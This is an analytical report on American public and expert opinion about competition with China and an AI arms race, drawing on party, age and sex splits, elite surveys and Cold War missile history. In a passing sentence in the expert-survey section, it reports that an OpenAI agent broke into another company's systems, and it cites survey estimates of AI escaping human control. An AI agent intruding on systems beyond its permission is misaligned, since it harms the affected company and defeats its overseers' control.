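Democrats changed their preferred policies more than their view of the danger. Between 2024 and 2025, the share who called China's rise a critical threat fell only from 46% to 44%. Support for engagement rose by 19 points, while support for higher tariffs fell from 39% to 14% and support for banning sensitive high-tech sales fell from 78% to 56%. If this shift was mainly a reaction to Trump, a Democratic president could persuade some of these voters to support tougher policies again. Pew's results give less support to this interpretation, because the share of Democrats who call China an enemy has halved since 2024.

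Republicans are more willing than independents or Democrats to accept higher prices to compete with China. In 2025, 57% of Republicans supported significantly cutting trade with China even at greater cost to consumers, compared with 28% of independents and 17% of Democrats, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. Republican support for such cuts had fallen from 77% in 2021.

The parties also rank their goals differently. In 2025, 68% of Republicans called keeping the US technological edge very important, and 58% said the same of avoiding a military conflict with China. Among Democrats, 71% called avoiding conflict very important, and 57% said the same of the technological edge. The Reagan Institute (2026) found a similar difference when it asked whether the United States should act decisively before threats grow or show restraint in case action creates larger problems. Sixty-four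 percent of Republicans preferred decisive action, and 66% of Democrats preferred restraint. The usual argument for an arms race is that a country should act before its rival gets stronger, which probably needs much less adapting for a Republican audience than for a Democratic one.

Yet the same survey found a smaller party split over China than over any other specific foreign policy issue (Yang 2026, *New US political divide emerges*). Its China questions were about grievances both parties share, such as fentanyl, while the parties disagree mostly about remedies such as tariffs.

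### Which party moved between 2024 and 2025

Support for engagement among all Americans rose from 40% to 53% in that year. Each party's contribution to the rise is its change in support multiplied by its share of the sample. The shares below are the earlier estimates based on the margins of error in the Council's 2024 report.

| Group | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Share of sample | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
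| Democrats | 47% | 66% | 19 points | 0.34 | 6.5 points |
| Independents | 44% | 56% | 12 points | 0.36 | 4.3 points |
| Republicans | 28% | 33% | 5 points | 0.30 | 1.5 points |
| Total | | | | 1.00 | 12.3 points |

Democrats account for just over half of the rise, independents for about a third and Republicans for an eighth. The Republican part may be sampling noise, because the Council's margin of error for Republicans was 4.2 points in 2024, and a change between two samples of that size has to reach about six points to be statistically significant.

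The published rise was 13 points, which leaves 0.7 unexplained. Rounding is enough to account for it. With these shares, the party figures give totals of 40.2% and 52.5%, which round to the published 40% and 53%. The calculation also assumes that the mix of parties stayed the same. If the 2025 sample had two points more Democrats and two points fewer Republicans, that alone would have added

0.02 × (66 − 33) = 0.7 points

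without anyone changing their mind.

The result depends somewhat on how many people count as independents. Gallup found that 45% of adults identified as independents in 2025 and 27% with each party, according to WIBC, an Indianapolis radio station. With those shares, independents contributed 5.4 points, Democrats 5.1 and Republicans 1.4. The Council's own shares are the right ones for its survey. The Council credits Democrats, but independents contributed almost as much. Republicans contributed little with either set of shares.

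The Council's January 2026 press release gives independents' support for engagement as 66% instead of 56%. This is almost certainly an error, because 66% would bring overall support to 56%, three points above the published figure.

The pattern reversed the following year, when a ten-point rise among Republicans contributed about three of the four points that national support gained by July 2026. Engagement now has more support in all three groups than in 2024, but this may partly reflect opposition to Trump's policy among Democrats and approval of it among Republicans. If so, another change in his policy would tend to move the two parties' support in opposite directions.

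### The split among Republicans

In July 2026, 63% of MAGA Republicans wanted to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred engagement. Trump, who had significantly softened his rhetoric toward China according to EconoTimes, was closer to non-MAGA Republicans than to MAGA Republicans on this question.

Kafura writes that Trump's base has not embraced this shift. That is true of where MAGA Republicans stand, but they may still have moved a long way toward him. The 2025 figure, 33% for engagement, covers all Republicans. Suppose that 61% of them were MAGA supporters then, as in 2026, and that support among the others was already 57%. MAGA support for engagement would have been

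(33 − 0.39 × 57) / 0.61 = 18%

and would have nearly doubled to reach about 34% in 2026. If MAGA Republicans had instead stayed at 34% throughout, support among other Republicans would have risen from 31% to 57%. Probably both groups moved.

Many Republicans wanted more trade pressure on China than Trump was applying. In May 2026, when his administration was negotiating over existing tariffs, Michigan Public reported that three-quarters of Republicans favored higher tariffs on Chinese goods. That spring, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found that MAGA Republicans considered the tariffs a success and that other Republicans sharply disagreed.

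Trump can probably keep bargaining with Xi despite this, because Republicans trust him personally. In March 2026, 71% of them were confident that he could make good decisions about China policy, down seven points from the previous August, according to Silver and Clancy. A Republican successor without that trust might find a friendly summit harder to defend. Even with their trust in Trump, a majority of MAGA Republicans have not adopted his view on this issue.

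Estimates of the MAGA movement's size vary widely. The Council counts 61% of Republicans as MAGA supporters. Republicans made up about 30% of its 2024 sample, so MAGA Republicans are about 18% of adults. The Reagan Institute (2026) also counted independents who lean Republican, which raised the party's share to 42%. Of that group, 72% said they supported MAGA, or 30% of all respondents. MAGA supporters are well short of a majority in both estimates, but they are a large enough part of the party to decide a Republican primary.

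### Party differences on AI

Party gaps are smaller on AI than on China, and they disappear on some questions about caution. The table compares Democrats and Republicans, with the 2026 engagement figures estimated as above.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is an enemy (January 2026) | 14% | 44% | 30 |
| Ban sensitive high-tech sales to China (July 2025) | 56% | 83% | 27 |
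| Prefer engagement with China (July 2026) | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (June 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
| Not enough regulation of AI (July 2026) | 60% | 45% | 15 |
| AI is risky for society (2026) | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Prefer a careful approach to AI over speed (2024) | 75% | 75% | 0 |

Pew (the first and fourth rows) counts people who lean toward a party as members of it, and the Council does not. Differences of a few points between rows mean little for this reason, but the overall pattern is clear.

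Pew Research Center figures show that Republicans are 20 points more likely than Democrats to feel strongly that the United States should lead in AI. When people who call it "somewhat important" are included, 86% of Republicans and 69% of Democrats want their country to lead. A Democratic administration would have little reason to give up that goal, though its voters would not push very hard for it.

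Republicans' greater interest in leading may have more to do with their views of AI's benefits than of its risks. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that almost identical shares of Republicans and Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, but 84% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats considered it at least somewhat beneficial.

El Baz and Bach found bigger differences on AI regulation within the Democratic Party than between the parties. Seventy percent of liberal Democrats said there was not enough regulation, compared with 43% of moderate and conservative Democrats. Among Republicans, 54% of those outside the MAGA movement and 40% of those in it said the same, so non-MAGA Republicans were more likely to say this than moderate and conservative Democrats were. On engagement with China, the two groups of Democrats differed by only eight points. A vote in Congress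 on AI safety could divide both parties in a way that a vote on China tariffs would not.

The Council's 45% for Republicans is only a plurality. But in the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey, which almost everyone answered, majorities of Republicans, independents and Democrats said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

The even split on speed and safety comes from the 2024 AI Policy Institute poll that Public Citizen cites. It is the weakest row in the table, partly because of the poll's wording and partly because the poll was taken before Trump returned to office and made winning the AI race his policy. Republicans might answer differently today. Agreement between the parties can end quickly. On high-tech sales, the gap between them grew from five points to 27 in a year. The same could happen on AI if one party's leaders campaigned on safety and the other's on speed.

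### Age

Younger Americans worry less about China than older Americans do. Jin and Kafura found that in 2025, 62% of baby boomers and 56% of Generation X saw China's rise as a critical threat, but only 43% of millennials and 34% of Generation Z did. In March 2026, a quarter of Generation Z said China was no threat at all, compared with 4% of boomers. About 80% of the two older generations and 62% of millennials supported banning sensitive high-tech sales, while Generation Z was divided, with 49% in favor and 46% against.

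Age divides Republicans more than Democrats. Silver and Clancy found that 55% of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy, compared with 32% of younger Republicans. Among Democrats, 18% of the older group and 10% of the younger group said the same. The party gap was 37 points among older people and 22 points among younger people. Younger Republicans were closer to older Democrats on this question than to older Republicans.

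The age gap on AI leadership is wider than the party gap. Pew Research Center found that 26% of adults under 30 considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead, rising to 37% of those aged 30 to 49, 51% of those aged 50 to 64 and 56% of those 65 and over. More of the youngest group (36%) said that leading was not too important or not at all important than said it mattered greatly. Party explains little of this. Even if 20% of adults were Democrats when young and Republicans when old, the 20-point party gap would account for only

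0.20 × 20 = 4 points

of the 30-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups.

Dislike of AI may explain more of why young adults are less concerned about losing the AI race. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, compared with 39% of all adults. Gallup, which conducted the poll with Bentley University, notes that views became more negative this year, particularly among the young. Someone who expects AI to do harm has little reason to care which country is best at it. But no published data show whether the young people who dislike AI are also the ones who don't mind losing the race.

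### Generation or stage of life

Today's young adults might keep their current views of China for life, which would be a generational difference, or become more worried about China as they get older. Events can also change everyone's views at once, or affect some ages more than others. A single survey can't separate these explanations, because the younger people in it were also born later.

Repeated surveys can help show whether the age gap comes from ageing or from generation. If people who were 25 in 2005 were as relaxed about China as 25-year-olds are now, and have since become more worried than the rest of the country, ageing is the better explanation. If they have stayed less worried than older people as they moved into middle age, the difference is generational. Pew and Ipsos panels could provide an even better test, because they survey many of the same people more than once and could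 track how individuals' views change.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether Americans become more concerned about China as they age. Jin and Kafura write that younger Americans have consistently been less concerned about China's rise over the past two decades. This supports an ageing effect, since many of the young adults of 2006 are now over 40. However, millennials have not been catching up with boomers. The gap between them in seeing China as a critical threat was 9 points in January 2020, 22 points in 2023 and 19 points in 2025. It more than doubled in about three years, which is much too fast for ageing to explain. The pandemic and the events after it evidently alarmed older people more.

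Until recently, the generations hardly differed in their support for engagement with China. In 2024, between 38% and 42% of every generation preferred engagement. In 2025, support rose to 59% among Generation Z and 58% among millennials, but only to 48% among the two older generations. Ageing and upbringing cannot explain a gap that opened within a year. Younger people probably reacted more strongly to Trump's trade policy, partly because more of them are Democrats, and the gap could close as quickly under another president.

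The fall in Generation Z's sense of threat, from 50% in 2020 to 34%, is weak evidence of a lasting difference. In 2020 the only adults in Generation Z were aged 18 to 23, and a survey of 1,000 people would include about 100 of them, with a margin of error of ten points. The 50% is also higher than the 42% for boomers in January 2020, which is hard to reconcile with Jin and Kafura's statement that Generation Z has remained the least concerned.

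A lasting generational difference would still change national opinion slowly. Suppose that 1.5% of the adult population turns over each year, as young people reach 18 and older people die, and that the newcomers think like Generation Z and those they replace like boomers. The share of adults who see China's rise as a critical threat would fall over ten years by

10 × 0.015 × (62 − 34) = 4.2 points

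The same calculation for AI leadership, using the youngest and oldest groups in Pew's survey, gives a fall of 4.5 points, from 43% to about 38%. Jin and Kafura are right that generational replacement could widen the gap between Washington's policy and public opinion, but national support for engagement rose three times as much between 2024 and 2025 as replacement would reduce the sense of threat in a decade. Events and presidents will probably affect opinion more than replacement for years to come. Older Americans also vote at higher rates than young ones, so the electorate will change more slowly than the adult population.

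### Sex and education

Half of men call American leadership in AI extremely or very important, compared with 36% of women. Women are somewhat more likely to be Democrats, but that can't explain much of the difference. Even if the Democratic share were ten points higher among women than among men, and the Republican share ten points lower, the party gap on AI leadership would produce only a two-point difference between the sexes. Men and women also differ more over how important leadership is than over whether it is important, since 81% of men and 72% of women say it is at least somewhat important.

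Women are also more worried about the pace of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), cited by The Washington Stand, the news site of the conservative Family Research Council, found that 68% of women and 58% of men think AI is advancing too fast. The survey covered 5,119 adults, so the gap is too large to be due to chance. But most men share the worry, presumably including some of the half who feel strongly about leading.

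People with a bachelor's degree are more likely than people without one to care about the US leading in AI (50% to 39%). Party differences alone would produce the opposite gap, because graduates lean Democratic and Democrats care less about leading. Graduates may expect to gain more from AI, or they may know more about it. The second explanation would fit RAND's finding that people who are more familiar with AI are more likely to support American leadership. Graduates are also more likely than other adults to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries (62% to 46%).

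Reliably measuring Chinese Americans' views on rivalry with China and an AI arms race would require a dedicated survey, because national surveys include too few of them. They make up roughly 1.5% of adults, so even the Council's 2026 sample of 2,156 people would include only about 32, with a margin of error of around 17 points.

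## What foreign policy leaders and AI experts think

National security practitioners seem more evenly divided than the public over how fast to develop AI, though much of that gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. Most practitioners, like most of the public, want agreements to limit AI weapons. But surveys of leaders are small and rarely use the same questions as public polls.

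### Who answered the surveys

The University of Texas at Austin and the Chicago Council surveyed 449 foreign policy leaders from the executive branch, Congress, think tanks, interest groups, the media and academia. Busby, Tama and Monten (2026) report in *US Foreign Policy Leaders Say America Should Take an Active Role* that 93% want the United States to take an active part in the world, including 83% of Republicans, 90% of independents and 98% of Democrats. The leaders split by party over Trump's decisions. Ninety-eight percent of Democrats called the Iran war wrong, while 58% of Republicans called it right. All the Democrats said tariffs were bad for the US economy, while 53% of Republicans said they were good for it.

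These figures show roughly how many leaders from each party took part. If r is the share of Republicans and d the share of Democrats, and the total is a simple average, then

83r + 98d + 90(1 − r − d) = 93

d = (3 + 7r) / 8

If Republicans were 20% of the sample, Democrats were 55%. Whatever the Republican share was, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about a third of the sample, or by at least 20 points after allowing for rounding. In the Council's 2024 sample of the public, the difference was about four points.

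The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, surveyed 79 former officials and China experts in December 2025. A majority had more than 20 years of experience and were proficient in Mandarin (Lin, Hart et al., *Surveying the Experts*, 2026).

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey on AI by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank. IST invited 350 people to take the survey between April and July 2026, and 111 completed it. The researchers found these people through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. Of the respondents, 87% had worked for the US government or still did. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, supported the project.

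The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) covers more than 350 experts from around the world, so its totals don't describe American leaders. Most of its questions are about what respondents expect by 2035, which may be very different from what they want.

CSIS and IST did not draw random samples, so a margin of error would mean little. Even a random sample of 79 people would have a margin of 11 points. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that people who worry about AI may have been more willing to spend up to 50 minutes on IST's questions. Former officials may also think differently from those now in office, who have to carry out Trump's policy.

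Both surveys are also somewhat out of date. CSIS finished its survey before the three summits of 2026. IST closed its survey just before the disclosure that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems, as the survey's lead author notes in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026).

### What leaders think about China

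About a third of the experts in the CSIS survey expected relations with China to become more antagonistic in 2026, a third expected more cooperation, and a third expected little change. The summits since then suggest that those who expected more cooperation were closest.

The experts were more worried about Taiwan. Forty-one percent thought the risk of a US-China war over the island was higher for the next three years than it had been a year earlier, while 24% thought it was lower. The share of the public calling China an enemy was falling at about the same time, but someone can think a war has become more likely without becoming more hostile to China. Sixty-eight percent of the experts also agreed that China saw the United States as less committed to defending Taiwan than a year before, a perception that could make war more likely.

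None of CSIS's 17 questions were about AI, US export controls or the choice between engaging China and limiting its power. On these subjects, officials' actions are better evidence of their views. Biden and Trump have both restricted chip sales to China, and most of the public supports such bans. But Trump also delayed a control as part of a trade deal, so he evidently considers it less essential than its supporters do.

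The gap between Washington and the public on engagement with China has changed several times. When Washington adopted great power competition in 2017, most of the public still preferred engagement. The public moved closer to Washington's view between 2020 and 2024, then moved away again. Trump's summits have since brought policy nearer to the public's preference. A single survey of leaders and the public would therefore be a poor guide to how far apart they usually are.

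### AI risk and the need to deploy

IST asked practitioners how they would balance the speed of AI development against safety. Thirty-eight percent chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned toward safety or strongly prioritized it, and 29% leaned toward speed or strongly prioritized it. Only 2% strongly prioritized speed, compared with 12% for safety. Among those who took a side,

32 / (32 + 29) = 52%

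preferred safety. In the public polls described earlier, the same calculation gave between 57% and 90%.

The table compares practitioners' other answers with the nearest questions to the public. "Risk and benefit" covers only people who gave a definite view.

| Subject | IST practitioners | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI and security | 54% expect AI to raise the risk of US-China escalation, 7% expect it to reduce it | 41% expect AI to make national security risks worse, 37% better |
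| Limits on AI weapons | 61% favor arms control agreements, 10% oppose them | 74% favor working toward a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons |
| Risk and benefit | 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for AI leadership | 65% say AI's benefits are not worth its risks |

Practitioners seem more pessimistic than the public about AI's effect on security, but not more inclined toward caution. Someone who expects AI to make a clash with China more likely could want to slow AI development or to have the United States better armed if one happens.

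The last row combines answers to two questions. IST asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing more than ten million people by 2050, and how high a probability society should accept in exchange for the benefits of AI leadership. Thirty-five percent said it should accept less than 1%, 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these, 45% put the risk in a higher range than their limit and 16% put it in the same range. Together, these two groups are 61% of the 56, or about 34 people, and 31% of everyone who took the survey.

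The Institute for Security and Technology's press release *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) presents this as the view of "a majority of national security experts", which is an overstatement. It also says that 33% of respondents expected AI to escape human control within ten years, but in the full results, 33% is the median estimate of how likely that is.

The 65% figure for the public comes from El Baz and Bach's survey and excludes people who said they didn't know enough. The public was judging social and political risks rather than mass deaths, so the similarity between 61% and 65% may be a coincidence. Still, there is no sign that people who work in national security are much more comfortable with AI's risks than other Americans are.

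### Whether leaders really think differently

Political scientists have often assumed that leaders reason about foreign policy differently from ordinary citizens. Joshua Kertzer argued in a 2022 article that the differences are smaller than they look. He collected experiments run on both groups, in which some people read one version of a scenario and others read another. For each experiment, he compared how much the change in wording affected each group.

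Guntermann and Lenz (2022) report in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer* that only 19 of Kertzer's 162 comparisons between leaders and the public (11.7%) showed a statistically significant difference. This result held up under their many further checks. Kertzer also found that leaders and the public had similar foreign policy attitudes once he accounted for their demographics. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Salient Foreign Policy Issues*, Peez calls the proposed explanation "mundane". Leaders differ from the public in education, age and income, and people with those characteristics tend to hold somewhat different views whether or not they have any power.

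Leaders and the public may react differently even in some of the 143 comparisons without a significant difference. In an experiment with 100 leaders, 50 reading each version, chance alone can shift the measured effect by about 20 points, so smaller real differences would often go unnoticed.

Party shows how the makeup of a group can create a gap. Suppose that leaders in the Texas-Chicago Council survey held the same views on engagement with China as their own party's supporters in the public. Kafura's 2026 results imply about 69% support among Democrats, 57% among independents and 43% among Republicans. With the party shares worked out above, support among leaders would be

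0.55 × 69 + 0.25 × 57 + 0.20 × 43 = 61%

compared with 57% among the public. The large Democratic majority among leaders would add only four points. A much bigger gap would need another explanation, such as differences in education or experience in government.

Kertzer's argument fits most of the evidence on AI. Practitioners and the public give similar answers on weapons treaties and on whether AI's benefits justify its risks. They appear to differ on speed and safety, but IST offered a middle answer and most polls of the public did not. When the Chicago Council let people choose both engaging and limiting China, more than half chose both. Many Americans would probably have chosen "balance" on AI too if Fox News had offered that answer.

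The makeup of IST's sample is a less convincing explanation for why practitioners and the public differ over speed. Most practitioners know a lot about AI, and better-informed people in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment supported regulation more strongly. IST's sample may also overrepresent people who worry about AI. Both factors would make practitioners look more cautious than the public, but they look less cautious. If the gap remained when both groups were asked identical questions, one explanation might be that working in national security makes people more willing to accept risk for speed.

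Kertzer's explanation doesn't hold on every issue. Weakliem (2023) found that leaders attach less importance than the public to controlling and reducing illegal immigration, and that demographic differences explain only a small part of the gap. Trade may be another exception, since Republican voters seem keener on tariffs than Republican leaders. About half of Republican leaders thought tariffs were good for the economy, while three-quarters of Republicans in the public wanted higher tariffs on Chinese goods, though the two questions differ.

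A gap between leaders and the public matters politically even if demographics explain all of it, because the people who make decisions in Congress and the Pentagon differ from the public in age and education.

Leaders may also be wrong about what the public wants. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 leaders and 13,687 members of the public, and found that leaders consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was. An official with that belief might underestimate support for an international agreement on AI, and might exaggerate the threat from China to win support for policies that voters would have accepted anyway.

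### How party leaders influence their followers

An elite cue is a position that a trusted politician or party takes and followers then adopt. Few people have time to study export controls or Chinese naval strategy, but most know which politicians they usually agree with. For example, a president describes China as a threat, news outlets repeat it, and supporters who had no strong opinion accept the president's judgment, some without hearing the argument behind it.

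Opinion should move the same way among all voters when leaders of both parties take the same position, and the parties' followers should move apart when their leaders disagree. Cues from leaders work less well when voters don't hear them, when leaders in the same party contradict each other, or when people already have firm views or can judge from experience, as they can when they see tariffs raise prices. People may also move away from a position because a politician they dislike has taken it.

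*A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (Kertzer and Zeitzoff, 2017) proposes a different account, in which people's own values and the views of those around them also shape their opinions. The two accounts are hard to tell apart using ordinary polls, because when voters and politicians agree, either group may have followed the other, or both may have reacted to the same events.

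### Whether leaders created the hostility to China

The timing supports the idea that leaders turned Americans against China after 2017. Gallup conducted its February 2018 poll two months after Trump's National Security Strategy identified China as a competitor. Favorable views fell between that poll and 2023, and more than half of the drop had happened by February 2020, before COVID-19 had affected most Americans. Opinion worsened among both Republicans and Democrats, as the theory predicts when leaders of both parties grow more critical.

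But Americans came to dislike China well before they turned against engagement. Support for engagement was still about two-thirds in 2019, after two years of official talk about competition and more than a year of trade war. It fell below half only in 2020, during the pandemic. China's own conduct, including its response to the 2019 Hong Kong protests, could also explain some of the change. Opinion of China also reached a low during the pandemic in many other countries, where people were not following cues from Washington. American leaders probably started or sped up the decline, but events also contributed a lot.

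Opinion since 2024 is a harder test for the theory. Democratic voters moved sharply away from competition with China in 2025, even from the technology bans that Biden had championed. Their support for engagement held steady or rose slightly when Trump softened his approach to China in 2026, which suggests they were not only reacting against him.

A better explanation may be that 2024 was an exception, and Democrats then returned to their long-standing preference for cooperation. Biden's support for competition may have kept them from it for a while, and Trump's tariffs gave them a reason to return. If so, leaders can shift opinion, but the effect fades when it conflicts with what their followers already value.

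It is too early to conclude that MAGA Republicans won't adopt a softer policy toward China, since the public took about three years to adopt the competitive policy of 2017. Most MAGA Republicans still want to limit China's power despite Trump's friendlier tone, but some have probably moved toward him already, and the Council's survey took place only two months after the Beijing summit. Trump had also spent years describing China as a country that cheats Americans, and his administration has continued to restrict chip sales while praising Xi. Followers who hear both messages can keep their old opinion without feeling that they disagree with him.

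Cues from leaders could affect opinions on AI more than opinions on China, because so many people say they don't know enough about AI. That would give presidents considerable power to make a race popular or unpopular. So far, though, 45% of Republicans say there is too little regulation of AI, despite Trump's enthusiasm. An experiment could measure his influence directly by asking people about a proposed limit on AI and telling a random half of them that Trump supports it.

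### Leaders who want speed and leaders who want limits

The Trump administration takes the clearest position in favor of speed. In its January 2026 strategy for military AI, quoted by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the Pentagon wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. In a June memorandum, the president told the Pentagon to rewrite its policy on autonomous weapons and give soldiers and intelligence analysts faster access to leading AI models. This is arms-race reasoning if the main risk of moving slowly is that China gets ahead.

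Many people who build AI want the government to prepare for a slower pace of development. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI could advance beyond human ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing AI development, not to stop alone. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a stricter measure, a prohibition on AI far more capable than people until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely.

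Some executives want the United States to stay ahead of China but also support limits on how it competes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants tighter export controls on China, but his company's contract negotiations with the Pentagon broke down in early 2026 over the use of AI for targeting in autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

The same mixture appears in IST's survey. Practitioners were most concerned that military AI could speed up decisions beyond commanders' ability to control them. Lethal systems acting without human authorization came second, and the loss of American technological superiority to an adversary's AI came third. In written answers, some respondents stressed winning the competition, while others would move resources to arms control even if that made American AI less capable. One thought the contest between the best American and Chinese models might matter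 less than which country's models other governments and armies adopt.

Only 10% of practitioners wanted to prioritize AI that is both highly autonomous and general-purpose. Leading companies are competing to build such systems. Many practitioners might therefore support a race for cyber defense or intelligence tools but not the current one. Philip Reiner, who runs IST, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argue in the survey's foreword for investing in the ability to test AI systems instead of putting more into "the capability race everyone is already running".

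Experts are more supportive of international agreements than confident that they will work. Although 61% of IST's respondents wanted arms control for AI weapons, respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the listed ways to prevent a catastrophe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports that more than 80% of respondents expected AI governance to be fragmented in 2035. Respondents considered a deal between the United States and China the most likely route to a binding agreement.

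The same experts were divided over the effect of protests against AI. Forty-four percent thought protests would lead to more coherent governance, and 35% thought they would have minimal impact. More than 70% expected a serious AI accident to make governance more coherent.

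## What the nuclear arms race shows about public consent

The United States kept up a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union for about four decades, under presidents of both parties. It is the best-documented test of whether voters in a democracy will support an arms race for that long. Their support rose and fell over that time. Around 1960, politicians argued for more missiles by appealing to many Americans' fear of falling behind. In the early 1980s, many Americans feared a nuclear war, and their protests helped push a reluctant President Reagan into arms talks.

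### Sputnik

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. Sputnik was harmless, but a rocket that could lift it might also carry a nuclear warhead to an American city. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of *Eisenhower for Our Time*, describes the reaction in Washington. Democrats blamed President Dwight Eisenhower's tight budgets for the Soviet lead. A month after the launch, the Gaither Committee, a panel Eisenhower had asked to study bomb shelters, warned that by 1959 American bombers might be almost defenseless against a missile attack. It proposed spending an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Eisenhower thought a large increase was unnecessary, but the defense budget rose by about $2 billion.

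Accounts differ on how much Sputnik frightened the public. According to *Ike Shrugged Off Sputnik* (American Heritage), Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles and long-distance rockets. By early 1958, more than a third thought the Soviets could wipe out most American cities within hours. But *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958), the record of an expert meeting a year after the launch, places any trauma "in Washington and not among the general public". It cites a poll in which 13% thought the United States had fallen dangerously behind, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level.

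The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because in both about half the public thought the Soviets were ahead. Most of those people expected the United States to catch up. Donald Michael, a social psychologist at the meeting, said that politicians and journalists had assumed the public was much more alarmed than it was. Eisenhower still had political reasons to give way. His approval rating fell from 79% in January 1957 to 57% that November, although a weak economy and the school desegregation crisis in Little Rock probably contributed.

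### The missile gap

The "missile gap" was a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that in late 1957 the CIA projected that the Soviets would have 100 such missiles by 1960, while Air Force intelligence projected 500. At the end of 1960, the Soviets had deployed two.

Photographs from U-2 spy planes made Eisenhower doubt the missile gap, but he couldn't mention them without revealing the flights. In JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the transcript of a panel discussion, the historian John Prados recalls that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators what was in the latest estimate. Senator Stuart Symington then asked him to divide 36 by 12. Dulles did, and the next day's *New York Times* reported that he had conceded a three-to-one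 Soviet advantage.

John F. Kennedy ran for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviets would be ahead in missiles in the early 1960s. Burkee (2004) reports that 47% of Americans believed that year that the Russians led in missile and rocket production, and credits Kennedy with convincing many of them. But about half the country had already believed this after Sputnik, so Kennedy probably sustained the belief more than he created it. He also had access to better information. The Arms Control Association notes that he preferred the Air Force's numbers to what Eisenhower's officials told Congress, and Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, disputes the excuse that Kennedy had no access to the intelligence. The Air Force could expect more bombers and missiles if people believed its estimates.

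The build-up continued after officials learned that the United States was not behind, although the belief that it was had helped to justify the build-up. Senior officials understood by about March 1961 that the country was ahead, according to the journalist Fred Kaplan on the JFK Library panel, and new intelligence settled the question late that year, according to CIA (1975). Yet Defense Secretary Robert McNamara asked for 100 more Minuteman missiles in hardened silos, 50 mobile ones and six missile submarines in the 1963 budget, according to *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*. The country went on to build 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

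President Kennedy asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara why they had to buy so many missiles. The historian Tim Naftali says the answer was political, because nobody wanted to risk a sudden Soviet program that would leave the United States behind four years later. Voters could blame a president for a disaster if he had built too few missiles, but few of them notice when a president builds too many.

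The pollsters asked who was ahead, not whether to pay for more missiles. Their results can't show that voters demanded the build-up, but they do show that politicians could call for one without having to persuade the public that a threat existed.

### The public as a thermostat

Public demand for military spending tends to fade once spending rises. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares this to a heating system that switches off when the room is warm enough. Surveys usually ask whether the government spends too little, too much or about the right amount on defense. The answers depend both on how much people want and on how much they are already getting:

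R = P* − P

P* is the level of spending the public prefers, and P is the actual level. R is the public's relative preference, which is positive when people want more spending and negative when they want less. When P rises, R falls, even if nobody has changed their mind about the right level.

If politicians respond to public demand, they move spending toward the preferred level. In a simple version, the change in spending each year is

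ΔP(t) = k × R(t − 1)

where k is the share of last year's gap that they close. Suppose spending starts at 100, the public prefers 120, and politicians close half the gap each year. In year 4 the rival country becomes less threatening, and the preferred level drops to 105.

| Year | Preferred level (P*) | Actual level (P) | Demand for more (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
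| 3 | 120 | 115 | 5 |
| 4 | 105 | 117.5 | −12.5 |
| 5 | 105 | 111.25 | −6.25 |

Demand for more spending falls by three-quarters between years 1 and 3, although the public's preferred level of defense stays the same. In year 4 the public wants cuts, but it still wants more than the starting level of 100. So when most people in a poll want less military spending, they may be reacting to a recent build-up rather than rejecting the competition.

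Wlezien tested the public's side of this model on American data from 1977 to 1991. He measured R as the percentage saying "too little" minus the percentage saying "too much", and used dislike of the Soviet Union to stand in for changes in P*. With A as the percentage growth in defense appropriations after inflation, and D as the percentage of people who disliked the Soviet Union minus the percentage who liked it, his result was

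ΔR = 11.5 + 0.66 × ΔD(this year) + 0.60 × ΔD(last year) − 2.7 × A

Each 1% rise in appropriations reduced net support for more spending by 2.7 points. If feelings about the Soviet Union didn't change, net support held steady when appropriations grew by

11.5 / 2.7 = 4.3% a year

Growth of 10% would have cut net support by 15.5 points in one year. Offsetting that every year would have required net dislike of the Soviet Union to rise by about 12 points a year (15.5 / 1.26). No country's unpopularity can grow that fast for long. On these figures, Americans would accept a steady military competition for many years, but a rapid build-up would lose public support unless dislike of the rival kept rising.

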